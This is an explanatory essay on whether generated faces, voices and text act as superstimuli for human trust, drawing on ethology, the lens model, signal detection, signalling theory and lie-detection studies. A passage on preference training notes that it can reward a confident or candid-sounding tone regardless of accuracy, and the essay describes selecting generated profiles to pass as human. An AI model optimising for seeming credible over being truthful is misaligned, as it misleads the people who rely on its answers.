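# Superstimuli in Human Trust Judgements: Why Generated Faces, Voices and Text Can Seem More Credible Than Genuine Ones

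## What a superstimulus is and what people judge when they judge trust

A superstimulus, or "supernormal stimulus", is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response is tuned to. Biologists coined the term for animals. The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues described the best-known cases between the 1930s and the 1950s, in birds and fish that responded more strongly to certain dummies than to the real thing. Psychologists have since asked whether people might similarly find faces, voices and text from generative models more credible than genuine ones. These models are computer programs that produce new images, sounds or text after training on many existing ones, and they can produce a warm smile or a candid tone with no warmth or candour behind it. The evidence that generated displays can seem more credible is strongest for still pictures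 of faces. Direct tests of generated emotion are few, and their results are mixed.

### Dummy eggs and gull beaks

Tinbergen observed that animals often respond to a small part of what they see. In spring, the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, has a red belly and drives other males from its territory. It attacks crude models with red undersides far more fiercely than lifelike models without the red. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) explained that innate behaviour depends on a few such "sign stimuli" and that the rest of the object has little effect. An experimenter can therefore create a superstimulus by exaggerating the one feature that matters and leaving out everything else.

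Eggs were convenient for testing this because a gull will roll a stray egg back into its nest. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, took about two hundred fake eggs to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the birds ignored flat eggs and showed little interest in square ones, but tried very hard to retrieve a very big egg with rounded corners. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, credits Baerends and his colleague Rudolf Drent with a stricter design than Tinbergen's, in which gulls chose between paired dummies over twelve breeding seasons. Colour is less settled than size. The Groningen museum says it does not interest the gulls, while another account of the herring gull tests gives a clear order of preference, with green first and red last.

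The gull's beak is the more famous case, and popular accounts tend to merge two findings about it. One concerns the red patch on the adult's yellow bill, which chicks peck to get food. Tinbergen showed newly hatched herring gull chicks cardboard heads with patches of different colours. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that the black patch drew more pecks than the red one in the original data, although textbooks report that red drew the most. Tinbergen later blamed a flaw in his method, since he had shown the red-patched head more often than the others, and he adjusted his figures to compensate. He eventually described an experiment with equal showings that he had never run. Carel ten Cate's essay on the affair, whose abstract Machteld (2013) reproduces on a blog, traces how the published versions moved further from the data over the years.

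Ten Cate's group then ran both experiments with replicas of the old models. When the chicks saw the red patch more often than the others, they lost interest in it, and it again did not rank first. When they saw every model equally often, red ranked first and the other models kept their order. So Tinbergen's hunch was right, although his original data did not show it.

The other finding is the actual superstimulus. In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at a model that looked nothing like a gull, a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip. They did not test this result statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did so with a closely related species. In one experiment, 31 incubator-hatched chicks gave the rod an average of 21.7 pecks in 30 seconds, against 17.1 for a card model of an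 adult head in profile. In another, with 22 chicks, the averages were 20.9 and 10.4. But a further group of 22 chicks pecked the two about equally, at roughly 22 and 20. Ross-Smith suggests this happened because nearly all the other models in that session shared most of the rod's features and may have roused the chicks to peck at everything. Tinbergen had warned of this problem in 1948, noting that a weak dummy shown soon after a strong one can get a stronger response because the animal is still excited.

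Ross-Smith also tested the rod's features separately. The white stripes accounted for most of its effect. Adding them to the ordinary card head raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1, whereas a long, thin, red bill without stripes drew fewer pecks than the ordinary head. Pecking peaked at a thickness of around 3 to 4.5 millimetres. Exaggeration therefore works only on some features and only up to a point. Nobody has settled why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it looked like the parent's bill seen from below, but a card model of that view drew no more pecks than the profile.

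### What an experiment must show

To count as a superstimulus, an artificial item has to draw a stronger response than the natural one. If the responses are equal, it is only a good imitation. The natural item also has to be a fair specimen. Male sticklebacks courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly more eagerly than a real, dead female with a flat one, but the comparison was unfair because females ready to spawn have swollen bellies. Tinbergen's own rule was to compare the best dummy with the live animal. By that standard, even the well-known red rod was not quite shown to be a superstimulus in Ross-Smith's tests, which compared it with painted card. In a separate experiment with flat models and real heads, the heavier and presumably older chicks turned from the flat models to the real heads.

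Identifying which feature produces the gain also takes care. Tinbergen compared two models that differed in only one respect, with rest between showings, and the red-patch episode is a good reason to equalize exposure to the models as well. This standard is demanding when applied to trust. A generated face that people rate only as highly as a real one does not meet it, and a higher rating than a set of unflattering snapshots is weak evidence.

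Popular writers have used the idea more loosely. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett, in her book *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), applied it to obesity, the appeal of television and much else. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, used the candy bar as his main example. It contains more sugar, salt and fat than any food our ancestors could find, and the market rewards its makers for taste whether or not it is nourishing. Both writers argue from examples, without the measured comparison attempted in the gull work. Yudkowsky's point about taste is still useful here, because taste is a signal that once accompanied something valuable, and manufacturers can now supply the signal on its own.

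### Four judgements

Tinbergen gave a herring gull an egg of normal shape painted bright red. The bird repeatedly started to sit on it, then broke off to peck at it. The egg's shape triggered the sitting and its colour triggered the pecking, so no single measure could describe how strongly the gull responded. Studies of trust face the same problem because people make at least four different judgements about a face, a voice or a text.

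| Judgement | Typical question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Human or generated | Is this a photograph of a real person? | The origin of the item, which the experimenter knows |
| Trustworthiness of the source | How trustworthy does this person look? | How the person behaves over time; for a generated face of nobody, nothing |
| Felt emotion | Is this smile a sign of real pleasure? | What the person felt at that moment, which others know only indirectly |
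| Truth of a statement | Is what she said true? | The facts |

The answers often differ from one another. An actor weeping on stage is plainly human but not bereaved, and a sincere friend can give wrong directions. A viewer who knows that a portrait is generated may still find the face trustworthy. Raters have scored generated faces as slightly more trustworthy than real ones, but those scores don't show whether anyone would believe a false statement from such a face. Researchers call the second answer in the table perceived trustworthiness and the third perceived authenticity, both of which are ratings of an impression rather than measures of honesty.

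The table does not include honesty. An honest speaker says what he believes, which may be false, and a liar can say something true by accident. In most lie-detection experiments this difference doesn't matter, because the experimenter asks people either to tell the truth or to lie about something they know well. Outside the laboratory, a false statement does not prove that the speaker is lying.

### Cues and the lens model

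None of the four things is directly visible, so the judge has to work from cues, meaning any features he can perceive and might use, such as a smile, a pause or an admission of doubt. The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a model of this process in the mid-twentieth century. It is known as the lens model because the judge sees the hidden fact only through the cues, as if through a lens.

A landlord must guess whether an applicant will pay the rent on time from a payslip, a letter from the last landlord, a firm handshake and steady eye contact. Each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it is related to paying on time, and a use, which is how strongly it influences the landlord's verdict. Both can be expressed as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For example, across many applicants, the payslip might have a validity of 0.5 and eye contact a validity of 0.05,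 while the landlord's verdicts correlate 0.2 with the payslip and 0.6 with eye contact. He would then tend to trust applicants who make steady eye contact, even if they have no income.

Later researchers turned the scheme into an equation. If we leave aside whatever the listed cues fail to capture, the landlord's accuracy (the correlation between his verdicts and what the tenants go on to do) is a product of three quantities:

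accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here Rₑ is how well the cues, when best weighted, predict payment. Rₛ is how consistently the landlord's verdicts follow the cues, and G is how closely his weighting matches the best one. If G is 0.5, Rₑ is 0.6 and Rₛ is 0.9, accuracy is 0.27. If every applicant can buy a flawless payslip and reference and learn to make good eye contact, Rₑ falls towards zero and so does accuracy, even though the landlord is as careful and consistent as before.

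A superstimulus for trust would be a cue, or a set of cues, that strongly influences trust judgements and that someone can exaggerate beyond the level found in honest people. Low validity alone does not make a cue a superstimulus. For example, a forged payslip as good as a real one deceives the landlord, but it does not make the forger look more solvent than the genuine earner.

### Truth bias and d′

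Judges also tend to favour one answer. With statements, they usually lean towards belief. Psychologists call this truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. A listener might hear 100 statements, half of them true, and accept 40 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. She would have called 70 statements true when only 50 were. She would be right about 80% of the true statements but only 40% of the false ones, so a test using only true statements would make her seem very perceptive.

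The statistic d′ ("d-prime") separates the ability to tell two classes apart from a lean of this kind. When the question is whether an item is human or generated, a hit is a human item judged human and a false alarm is a generated item judged human. Then

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% lies at the middle, so its z is 0; 70% lies 0.52 standard deviations above the middle, and 30% the same distance below. If a judge calls 70% of human faces human and 70% of generated faces human too, d′ is 0.52 − 0.52, or zero. He leans towards "human" and cannot tell the two apart. The listener above, with true statements in place of human faces, has a d′ of 0.84 − 0.25, about 0.59, which is a modest ability under a heavy lean.

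d′ can also be negative. If people judge 50% of human faces and 70% of generated faces to be human, d′ is 0 − 0.52, or about −0.52. Judges who saw no difference would score near zero, so a reliably negative score means that they are detecting some difference between the two sets but misinterpreting it. Researchers use the term hyperrealism when people judge generated items to be human more often than genuine ones. This is the closest counterpart so far to the gull chick and the rod, but only for the first judgement in the table. A negative d′ for humanness does not show that people trust the generated faces more, or that they believe the smiles are felt.

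### How generated items come about

Image generators learn from large collections of pictures. In one common design for faces, one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real photographs, and the errors the second detects are used to correct the first. In another, a network learns to recover pictures from random noise step by step. Language models learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people.

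Developers usually also train language models towards the answers that human raters prefer, which is called preference training. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well on those predictions. Raters often see little besides the answers themselves. If a confident tone or a frank-sounding admission sways them regardless of whether the answer is right, the training will favour those features too.

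## Theory: why a display made to be believed could beat a genuine one

Under the lens model, anyone who controls the cues that a verdict depends on has some control over the verdict, regardless of the truth. The model alone does not show that a generated display could be more convincing than an honest person's, but there are several distinct reasons why it might be.

### A judge who adds up cues

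Suppose a judge gives each cue a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each c is the strength of a cue, such as the warmth of a smile, and each w is the weight the judge gives it. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the score only to the extent that honest people show the cues more strongly than liars do. A generator that sets the cues directly can therefore raise the score without changing what is true.

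Suppose, as a simplified example, that warmth is the only cue and is measured in standard deviations, so about two thirds of speakers fall within one unit of the average. Liars average 0 and honest speakers 0.1, a figure assumed for illustration, so the two groups overlap almost completely. A generator's outputs have the same average and spread as the liars. One output taken at random is warmer than a random honest speaker about 47% of the time. But if someone generates 20 outputs and keeps the warmest, the one they keep averages about 1.87, which is warmer than about 96% of honest speakers.

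Selection alone produces the advantage, without exaggerating the cue. All 20 outputs are ordinary, and roughly one honest speaker in 26 is warmer than the average winner. The person selecting needs only a rough idea of what the judge likes and doesn't need to know anything about honesty. If his guesses correlate only 0.5 with the judge's scores, the output he picks still averages about 0.93 and beats about 80% of honest speakers.

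Adding cues makes the judge worse off. A display might be one standard deviation above average on each of nine unrelated, equally weighted cues. No single cue would look remarkable, because about one person in six is that high on each. But hardly anyone is that high on all nine, and the display's total score would be higher than those of more than 99% of honest speakers.

### Choosing among many outputs

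*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) came close to testing this model. In six experiments, the researchers showed 4,600 people short self-descriptions in the style of Airbnb, dating and freelancing profiles, and asked whether a person or a language model had written each one. In the three main experiments, people were right only 50 to 52% of the time. They agreed with one another slightly more than expected by chance, which suggests that they shared some mistaken habits. The researchers then estimated how much people relied on each cue and how well it indicated whether a person or a model had written the text.

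| Cue in the profile | Change in the odds that readers suspect a machine | Change in the odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | up 10.5% | up 23% |
| Repetition | up 8% | up 47% |
| Grammatical errors | up 5% | down 15% |
| First-person speech, family topics | down | no significant change |

Next they trained classifiers, which predicted the readers' verdicts correctly only about 58% of the time. The researchers generated a large number of new profiles, kept the 20% that the classifiers scored as most human, and showed a random sample of those to new readers. The readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the real ones and 51.6% of the unselected generated ones. The d′ was about zero for unselected generated profiles and about −0.36 for selected ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) wrote both the selected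 and the unselected generated profiles.

This is good evidence that selection works with a crude model of how readers judge, but weaker evidence that generated text has any special advantage, because the real profiles were a random sample. If Jakesch and colleagues had also kept only the most human-sounding fifth of the real profiles, the ratings of those might have risen just as much. The readers were also judging whether a person wrote each profile, not whether it was trustworthy.

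Random sampling soon brings diminishing gains. In the one-cue example, the best of 100 outputs averages about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. A search that alters the item itself can go further. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on image classifiers, warns that a scoring function can be right about nearly every natural input and still fail when someone uses it to guide an enormous search for unnatural ones. It describes experiments in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo adjusted pictures to change the answers of classifiers they had hardened against tampering. The adjustments were less than a quarter of the usual difference between two images, yet they also changed what people saw in pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect. The participants were naming what was in a picture, so the result doesn't bear directly on trust,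 but it does suggest that small changes of the right kind can shift human judgement a long way, as they can a classifier's. Preference training is a search of this general kind, with raters' choices as the score.

### Exaggeration and peak shift

Selection finds strong cues within the natural range. Tinbergen's red rod went outside that range, and peak shift, a common effect in animal learning, may help to explain why that can work. In 1959 H. M. Hanson reported that he had rewarded pigeons for pecking at a light of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green, but not at one of a slightly longer wavelength. Afterwards the birds pecked most at about 540 nanometres, further from the unrewarded light than the rewarded one was. The shift was larger when the two training colours were closer together.

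A traditional explanation, from Kenneth Spence in the 1930s, subtracts an animal's tendency to hold back from its tendency to respond. Suppose the tendency to respond is 10 at the rewarded stimulus, 8 one step away, 4 two steps away and 1 three steps away. The tendency to hold back is centred on the unrewarded stimulus, one step to the left, and has the same shape but 60% of the height. The net response is 10 − 4.8, or 5.2, at the rewarded stimulus. One step to the right it is 8 − 2.4, or 5.6, and a step beyond that it falls to 3.4. The animal therefore responds most to a stimulus it was never rewarded for, because that stimulus is further from the one it learned to avoid.

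Trust might work in the same way if people learn its cues by contrast, say from warm people who treated them well and cold people who did not. They would then most trust someone a little warmer than anyone they had learned from. People can learn facial cues quickly. Experimenters have paired arbitrary features with trustworthy or untrustworthy behaviour, and after brief training the features swayed participants' trust and hiring decisions. It is less clear that ordinary life provides such consistent examples. If honest people are barely warmer than liars, a person will meet many warm liars and cold honest people, and may learn little from them.

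Peak shift occurs with human facial expressions. McClay (2020) paired an electric shock to the wrist with a slightly happy face for one group and a slightly fearful face for another, then showed people other versions of the same face. In both groups, bodily arousal was strongest for the most exaggerated expression, even when that was a broad smile. The response to happy faces faded during testing, while the response to fearful ones lasted. The study tested learned fear, so it doesn't show whether trust shifts in the same way.

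An exaggerated preference can also come from following a rule. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found that people's responses in a discrimination task first showed a peak shift, then changed during the test to rise steadily along the scale. The early pattern was associated with being unable to say how the training items differed. Once people can state a rule such as "the warmer, the better", they may apply it with no upper limit. If an experiment strengthens a trust cue step by step, trust should therefore rise steadily when judges have a rule in mind and peak just beyond the familiar range when they don't.

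*Chickens prefer beautiful humans* (2002) trained chickens to react to an average female face but not to an average male one, or the reverse. The birds' later preferences among faces matched the sexual preferences of university students, and the paper suggests that human preferences arise from general properties of nervous systems. A blog post by jefftk, *Chickens Prefer Extrapolated Examples* (2013), suggests instead that the birds extrapolated from the contrast they had just learned. That seems the safer reading. It makes the study poor evidence about human beauty, but a fair illustration of how training on two average faces can produce a preference for a third that is more extreme than either.

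### Closeness to the centre

Exaggeration would sometimes be the wrong strategy. When raters judged a series of faces that ran through the typical face towards a very attractive one, trustworthiness ratings peaked around the typical face, while attractiveness ratings kept rising past it. Someone who judges this way compares each face with a prototype, a mental average of the faces they have seen, and trusts it less the more it differs from that average in any direction.

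Very few real faces are close to average on every feature. If a face had ten unrelated features, only about one person in 15,000 would be within half a standard deviation of the average on all ten. A generator that learns the arrangements common to many pictures might produce such faces much more often, though only measurement can show whether it does. Such a face could draw a stronger response than nearly any natural one, even though none of its features is large, bright or extreme. It would count as a superstimulus by the usual definition, but peak shift would not explain it, and exaggerating its features would weaken the effect.

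### Displays without mixed signals

A sincere person who is apologizing may also be embarrassed, tired or afraid of the reply, and some of that will show. A generator can leave out these stray signals. In the additive model, however, leaving them out gives no advantage on its own, because they raise a score as often as they lower it. A display of exactly average warmth, repeated without variation, still scores higher than only half of the genuine displays.

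Cleaning up a display helps only if the judge penalizes a bad cue more than he rewards a good one. In the extreme case, the judge looks at five unrelated cues and goes by the weakest. Honest speakers again average 0.1 on each cue. A display that sits at exactly 0 on all five, the liars' average, would seem more credible to this judge than about 95% of honest speakers, because only about 5% of them are above 0 on every cue.

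The profile experiments contain a small example of this. A separate group of readers noticed grammatical problems in 19.6% of the human profiles and 14.8% of the generated ones. As the table shows, people tended to take such errors as a sign that a profile was generated, so errors counted against the human profiles more often. But the effect of errors was slight, and tidy prose is quite different from a face without mixed feelings.

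### The costs that keep signals honest

If warmth or candour persuades people, one might ask why liars have not all learned to show it already. The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi gave an influential answer in 1975, when he proposed that signals are reliable because they are costly. A peacock's train is a handicap, he argued, and only a bird in good condition can survive with one. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that persuaded most biologists. In it a male's fitness is

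fitness = pʳ × qᵃ

where a is how much he advertises and q is his quality, between 0 and 1. The first term, pʳ, is his success in mating, which rises with advertising. The second, qᵃ, is his chance of survival, which falls. Suppose that doubling a from 1 to 2 brings 40% more mating success. For a strong male with a quality of 0.9, survival drops from 0.9 to 0.81, and his fitness rises by 26%. For a weak male with a quality of 0.5, survival drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and his fitness falls by 30%. Only the strong male gains from advertising more, so females can rely on the signal.

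Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that biologists, Grafen included, misread this result. The strong male in the example wastes nothing, and the weak one stays honest because bluffing would harm him more than it would help him. An honest signaller need not give up anything. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, extend the argument to deception. They expect honesty where good and bad signallers face different trade-offs, and mimicry where the trade-offs are the same. For example, a harmless butterfly can mimic a poisonous species if growing the wing pattern involves the same trade-offs for both. They also point to an experimental game with human players, in which honesty appeared whenever the trade-offs differed, even if the signal was free or profitable to send. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human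 signals honest, while others are deceptive?*, Zachar suggests asking what a particular individual would have to give up to fake the signal.

Zahavi's critics seem to have the stronger case. He holds that any display that is easy to produce is unreliable, but on their view a candid tone can be easy to adopt and still informative, as long as it serves honest people better than liars. The danger is that a generator makes that tone available to both on equal terms.

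Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, apply similar reasoning to mental effort. A detailed apology is persuasive partly because the offender must have understood the harm to describe it, and partly because he cared enough to think it through. A language model can supply the details for an offender who has done neither. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people found apologies less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. AI help with spelling did not have this effect. Presumably the effect depends on the reader knowing or suspecting that a machine wrote the apology.

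A signal can still be informative when it takes less effort to produce, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out. For example, a tailored job application might take a good writer one hour and a poor writer four, and each might be willing to spend up to an hour and a half for a better chance of a job. Only the good writer will send one. That is still true if a tool halves both times. But if the tool lets both finish in five minutes, everyone sends a tailored application and employers learn nothing from it.

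Something close to this happened on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker as much as lowering the bid by $26. At that time, tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted success at the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. In the paper's simulation of a market without such signals, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

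Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a cover-letter tool that the same site introduced in April 2023. Using it raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, enough to lift an average letter above about 90% of the rest. But access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a reply by only about 5%, and that estimate was fragile. The link between tailoring and replies weakened within a month and fell by 52% over the whole period. Experienced employers adjusted more, and employers in general relied more on workers' past reviews.

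Easier faking therefore explains why liars might come to look as good as honest people, but not why they would look better. They would look better only if a generator also pushed the cue higher than honest people do and judges kept rewarding it. Employers who see dozens of letters for every job can notice that tailoring has become common, but people judging faces may be slower to adapt. In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (2012), Rezlescu, Duchaine and colleagues had people decide how much money to entrust to partners, and trustworthy-looking partners received 42% more. When players also had information about past behaviour, the premium shrank to 6%. The title calls the features unfakeable because people cannot rearrange their own faces, but a face generator can produce those features.

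### Simpler explanations

People may rate generated items higher than genuine ones for reasons unrelated to this theory. Four ordinary explanations need to be ruled out first, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Better photographs: even light and sharp focus flatter the generated faces | The gap closes when the real people sit for portraits of equal quality |
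| Smiles: more of the generated faces are smiling | The gap closes when raters compare smiling faces only with smiling faces |
| Curated items: researchers threw out the poor outputs | The gap shrinks with random outputs, or when researchers select the real items just as strictly |
| Poor human baselines: the real items are careless snapshots, stiff acting or hurried writing | The gap closes against the most convincing human examples |
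| Superstimulus | The gap survives all these corrections |

In the one-cue example, the best of 20 honest speakers would average 1.97 and beat the best of 20 generated outputs, so an experiment that selects the best displays on only one side cannot show that generation itself makes a display more credible. Outside the laboratory, however, one-sided selection is normal and gives fraudsters a real advantage. A fraudster can choose the best of 20 generated portraits, while an honest person has only his own face. Similarly, a model that produces more smiles may well win more trust, but by using an ordinary cue more often.

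The idea also has to be falsifiable. The decisive experiment for the exaggeration version would strengthen one cue in steps, from weak to well beyond anything found in honest people, while holding everything else constant. If trust levelled off or fell once the cue reached the top of its natural range, the superstimulus account would be wrong for that cue. The prototype version needs a different test because it implies that trust peaks at the average. It would be wrong if generated faces were still trusted more than equally average real faces.

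"Superstimulus" is more than a grand name for effective imitation, because the two ideas lead to different expectations. An imitation can at best equal its original, so making it more faithful should always help. Making a superstimulus more faithful can weaken the response, as repainting the red rod to look like a gull would.

The sceptic is right about some of the mechanisms. A liar who borrows the tone of a sincere apology is imitating, and so, in a sense, is someone who picks the warmest of 20 outputs, since a few honest people are just as warm. "Effective imitation of unusually convincing people" describes these cases well. The term "superstimulus" is justified only when a display draws more trust than the most convincing genuine examples, whether by exaggerating a cue or by coming closer to the average than real people do.

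## Lie-detection studies: the signs people rely on and the signs that work

Psychologists have spent decades measuring which cues make a speaker seem honest and which cues honest speakers show more often than liars do. If people judge like the additive judge in the previous section, they should give a lot of weight to cues that have little to do with honesty. All the speakers in these studies were human, so we can't tell from them whether the same cues mean anything in a language model.

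### The standard experiment

In a lie-detection experiment, researchers film volunteers, usually students, whom they have asked to lie or tell the truth about an opinion or something they have seen. Other volunteers, who have never met the speakers and cannot check the facts, judge who is lying from the clips alone. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges in all. In a typical experiment, 41 judges watched 16 speakers make one statement each. The statements lasted just under a minute, and half of them were lies.

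Judges were correct about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They accepted 61% of the true statements but caught fewer than 48% of the lies. The average d′ was 0.24, less than half that of the imaginary listener in the first section. Results varied little between experiments, and police officers and other professionals did no better than students.

Seeing the speaker helped very little. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had only the sound and 54% for those who had both. In experiments that directly compared transcripts with silent video, people distinguished lies from truths better with transcripts.

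Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine a liar as tormented and ashamed, and doubt anyone who looks that way. Honest people can look that way too if they are anxious to be believed. Judges of silent video called 54% of statements true when speakers had no special reason to care about being believed, but 47% when speakers did have a reason, whether or not they were lying. These percentages come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. If the explanation is right, though, having a lot at stake makes an honest person look less credible, a disadvantage that generated faces don't have.

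### How weak the cues are

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible signs of lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense. Their stories also had fewer ordinary imperfections, such as admitting they had forgotten something. But most of the signs had only a weak link with lying or no detectable link. The links were stronger when speakers badly wanted to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake and not just money.

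Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, examined 57 cues from the same data and found that their average correlation with lying was only 0.09. If liars tend to show more of a cue and the correlation is this weak, a randomly chosen liar will show more of it than a randomly chosen truth-teller about 55% of the time.

Even this may overstate how well the cues work. An experiment with 20 or 30 speakers can reliably detect only a large difference. When a weak cue reaches statistical significance in such a small sample, chance has usually exaggerated it. If journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, simulated this process. He concluded that small samples, selective publication and the small number of estimates for many cues may have greatly inflated the reported effects, and that the literature holds too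 little information to tell a real cue from a false positive. His simulations give a reason to distrust cues with unusually large reported effects, which are the ones people are most tempted to use, but they do not show that any particular cue is worthless.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

People may be bad at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because there are no good ones. The first explanation was long the popular one, mainly because of how people answer when researchers ask them how they spot lies. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, though liars hardly do this. But people may not know what sways them, so Hartwig and Bond looked at whom they believed rather than what they said, using 153 groups of speakers and 66 cues. Some of the results appear below, with positive numbers favouring honesty.

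| Cue | Correlation with being judged honest | Correlation with telling the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Tells a plausible story | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Has a pleasant face | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Sounds direct | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Seems cooperative | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Gives many details | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Makes eye contact | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Smiles | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Seems nervous | −0.30 | −0.12 |
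| Seems indifferent | −0.42 | −0.45 |

The cues that judges treat as signs of lying tend to be those that liars do show, with a correlation of 0.59 across the 57 cues. But judges rely on the cues much too heavily. Their average use of a cue was 0.25, nearly three times its average validity of 0.09. Part of that gap may be statistical, because averaging the verdicts of dozens of judges removes noise from the measure of use but not from the measure of validity.

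Using the lens equation from the first section, with the terms in the same order, Hartwig and Bond arrived at

0.93 × 0.36 × 0.63 = 0.21

Judges' accuracy is low mainly because all the cues to lying are weak. If judges weighted the cues perfectly, G would rise from 0.93 to 1, but accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they were also perfectly consistent, accuracy would reach 0.36. In other fields where psychologists have used the equation, the cues predict the right answer at about 0.80. If the cues predicted lying that well, the same imperfect judges would reach 0.47.

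The figure of 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond calculated it rather than measuring it directly. They divided the accuracy by the other two numbers, which came from different sets of experiments, and assumed that judges pick up nothing useful beyond the listed cues. When they relaxed that assumption, G fell to somewhere between 0.73 and 0.86, which is still high. Their calculation is also in some tension with Luke's argument. If inflated findings had pushed up the 0.36, and its true value were below 0.33, the same calculation would put G above 1, which is impossible, so judges would have to be noticing something that the researchers had not coded.

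Seeming competent and having a pleasant face are the most promising cues in the table for someone who wants to be believed without being honest. Both correlate with being judged honest but hardly at all with telling the truth. The evidence on competence is thin, though, because its correlation with telling the truth comes from only three experiments with 90 speakers. Its correlation with being judged honest also doesn't show that seeming competent makes people believe a speaker, since judges who like a speaker may rate him as competent, pleasant and honest all at once. Smiling made almost no difference to judgements of honesty, so a friendly signal doesn't necessarily make a speaker more believable.

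In an experiment at the University of Edinburgh, pairs of people played a game in which they could lie whenever they liked. The researchers coded more than 1,100 utterances for 19 possible signs of lying, such as pauses and shifts of gaze. Listeners reacted within a few hundred milliseconds to the signs commonly associated with lying, but speakers showed those signs more often when they were telling the truth. Liars may suppress the signs they know people look for. Hartwig and Bond found no such general pattern, so the result may depend on the game, in which both players were thinking about lying throughout.

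### People who look honest

The American communication researcher Timothy Levine attributes the low accuracy to differences between speakers. Some people come across as honest whatever they are saying, while others arouse doubt even when they tell the truth. This "demeanour" is a set of behaviours and impressions, such as confidence and friendliness, that tend to go together. Levine argues that for most people it is unrelated to whether they are lying.

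The same judges can seem good or bad at detecting lies depending on the speakers' demeanour. Suppose they believe relaxed speakers 80% of the time and awkward speakers 40% of the time, regardless of the truth. If the relaxed speakers all tell the truth and the awkward ones all lie, the judges will be right 70% of the time, with a d′ of about 1.1. If the two groups swap roles, the judges will be right 30% of the time, with a d′ of about −1.1. Levine and his colleagues assembled sets of clips of both kinds, and accuracy rose with the first kind and fell with the second.

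Demeanour can therefore make the human baseline too low even when researchers choose the genuine items carefully. An experiment with only 16 speakers might include several awkward ones by chance, which would make any generated items shown beside them seem more credible.

If demeanour were all that mattered, accuracy over many experiments should average 50%. Levine attributes the extra few points to a small number of very bad liars. As a rough estimate from Bond and DePaulo's figures, about one liar in seven would have to be this bad for judges to catch 47.5% of the lies. The estimate assumes that these liars give themselves away to everyone and that judges believe all other speakers 61% of the time, whether they are lying or not.

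The evidence that some people are unusually transparent liars is mixed. In one experiment, participants took turns judging one another, and the data suggested that one of them was such a liar. But an analysis of more than 45,000 judgements, with several messages from each speaker, found no difference in how easy speakers were to judge, only in how easy individual messages were. Perhaps most people occasionally tell a lie badly. The analysis was also consistent with Levine's broader point that accuracy depends on whether a speaker's demeanour happens to match their honesty.

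Both ideas are part of Levine's truth-default theory, a set of 12 propositions. According to the theory, people normally accept what they hear without considering that it might be a lie. They consider it only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie, a clash with known facts, a warning from someone else or a shifty manner. This habit works well as long as most of what they hear is honest.

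The benefit of tending to believe people does not show up in the standard experiment, because half of its statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) takes up this point in a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data. If only one statement in ten were a lie and the judges kept the same habits, their tendency to believe people would make them right 60% of the time instead of 54%, but only about 12% of their accusations would be correct.

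A rival account, the adaptive lie detector theory, holds that people have no default judgement and use good evidence when they have it, otherwise going by what is usual in the situation. Where lies are common but nothing in particular arouses suspicion, this theory predicts that people will be wary, while truth-default theory predicts that they will not.

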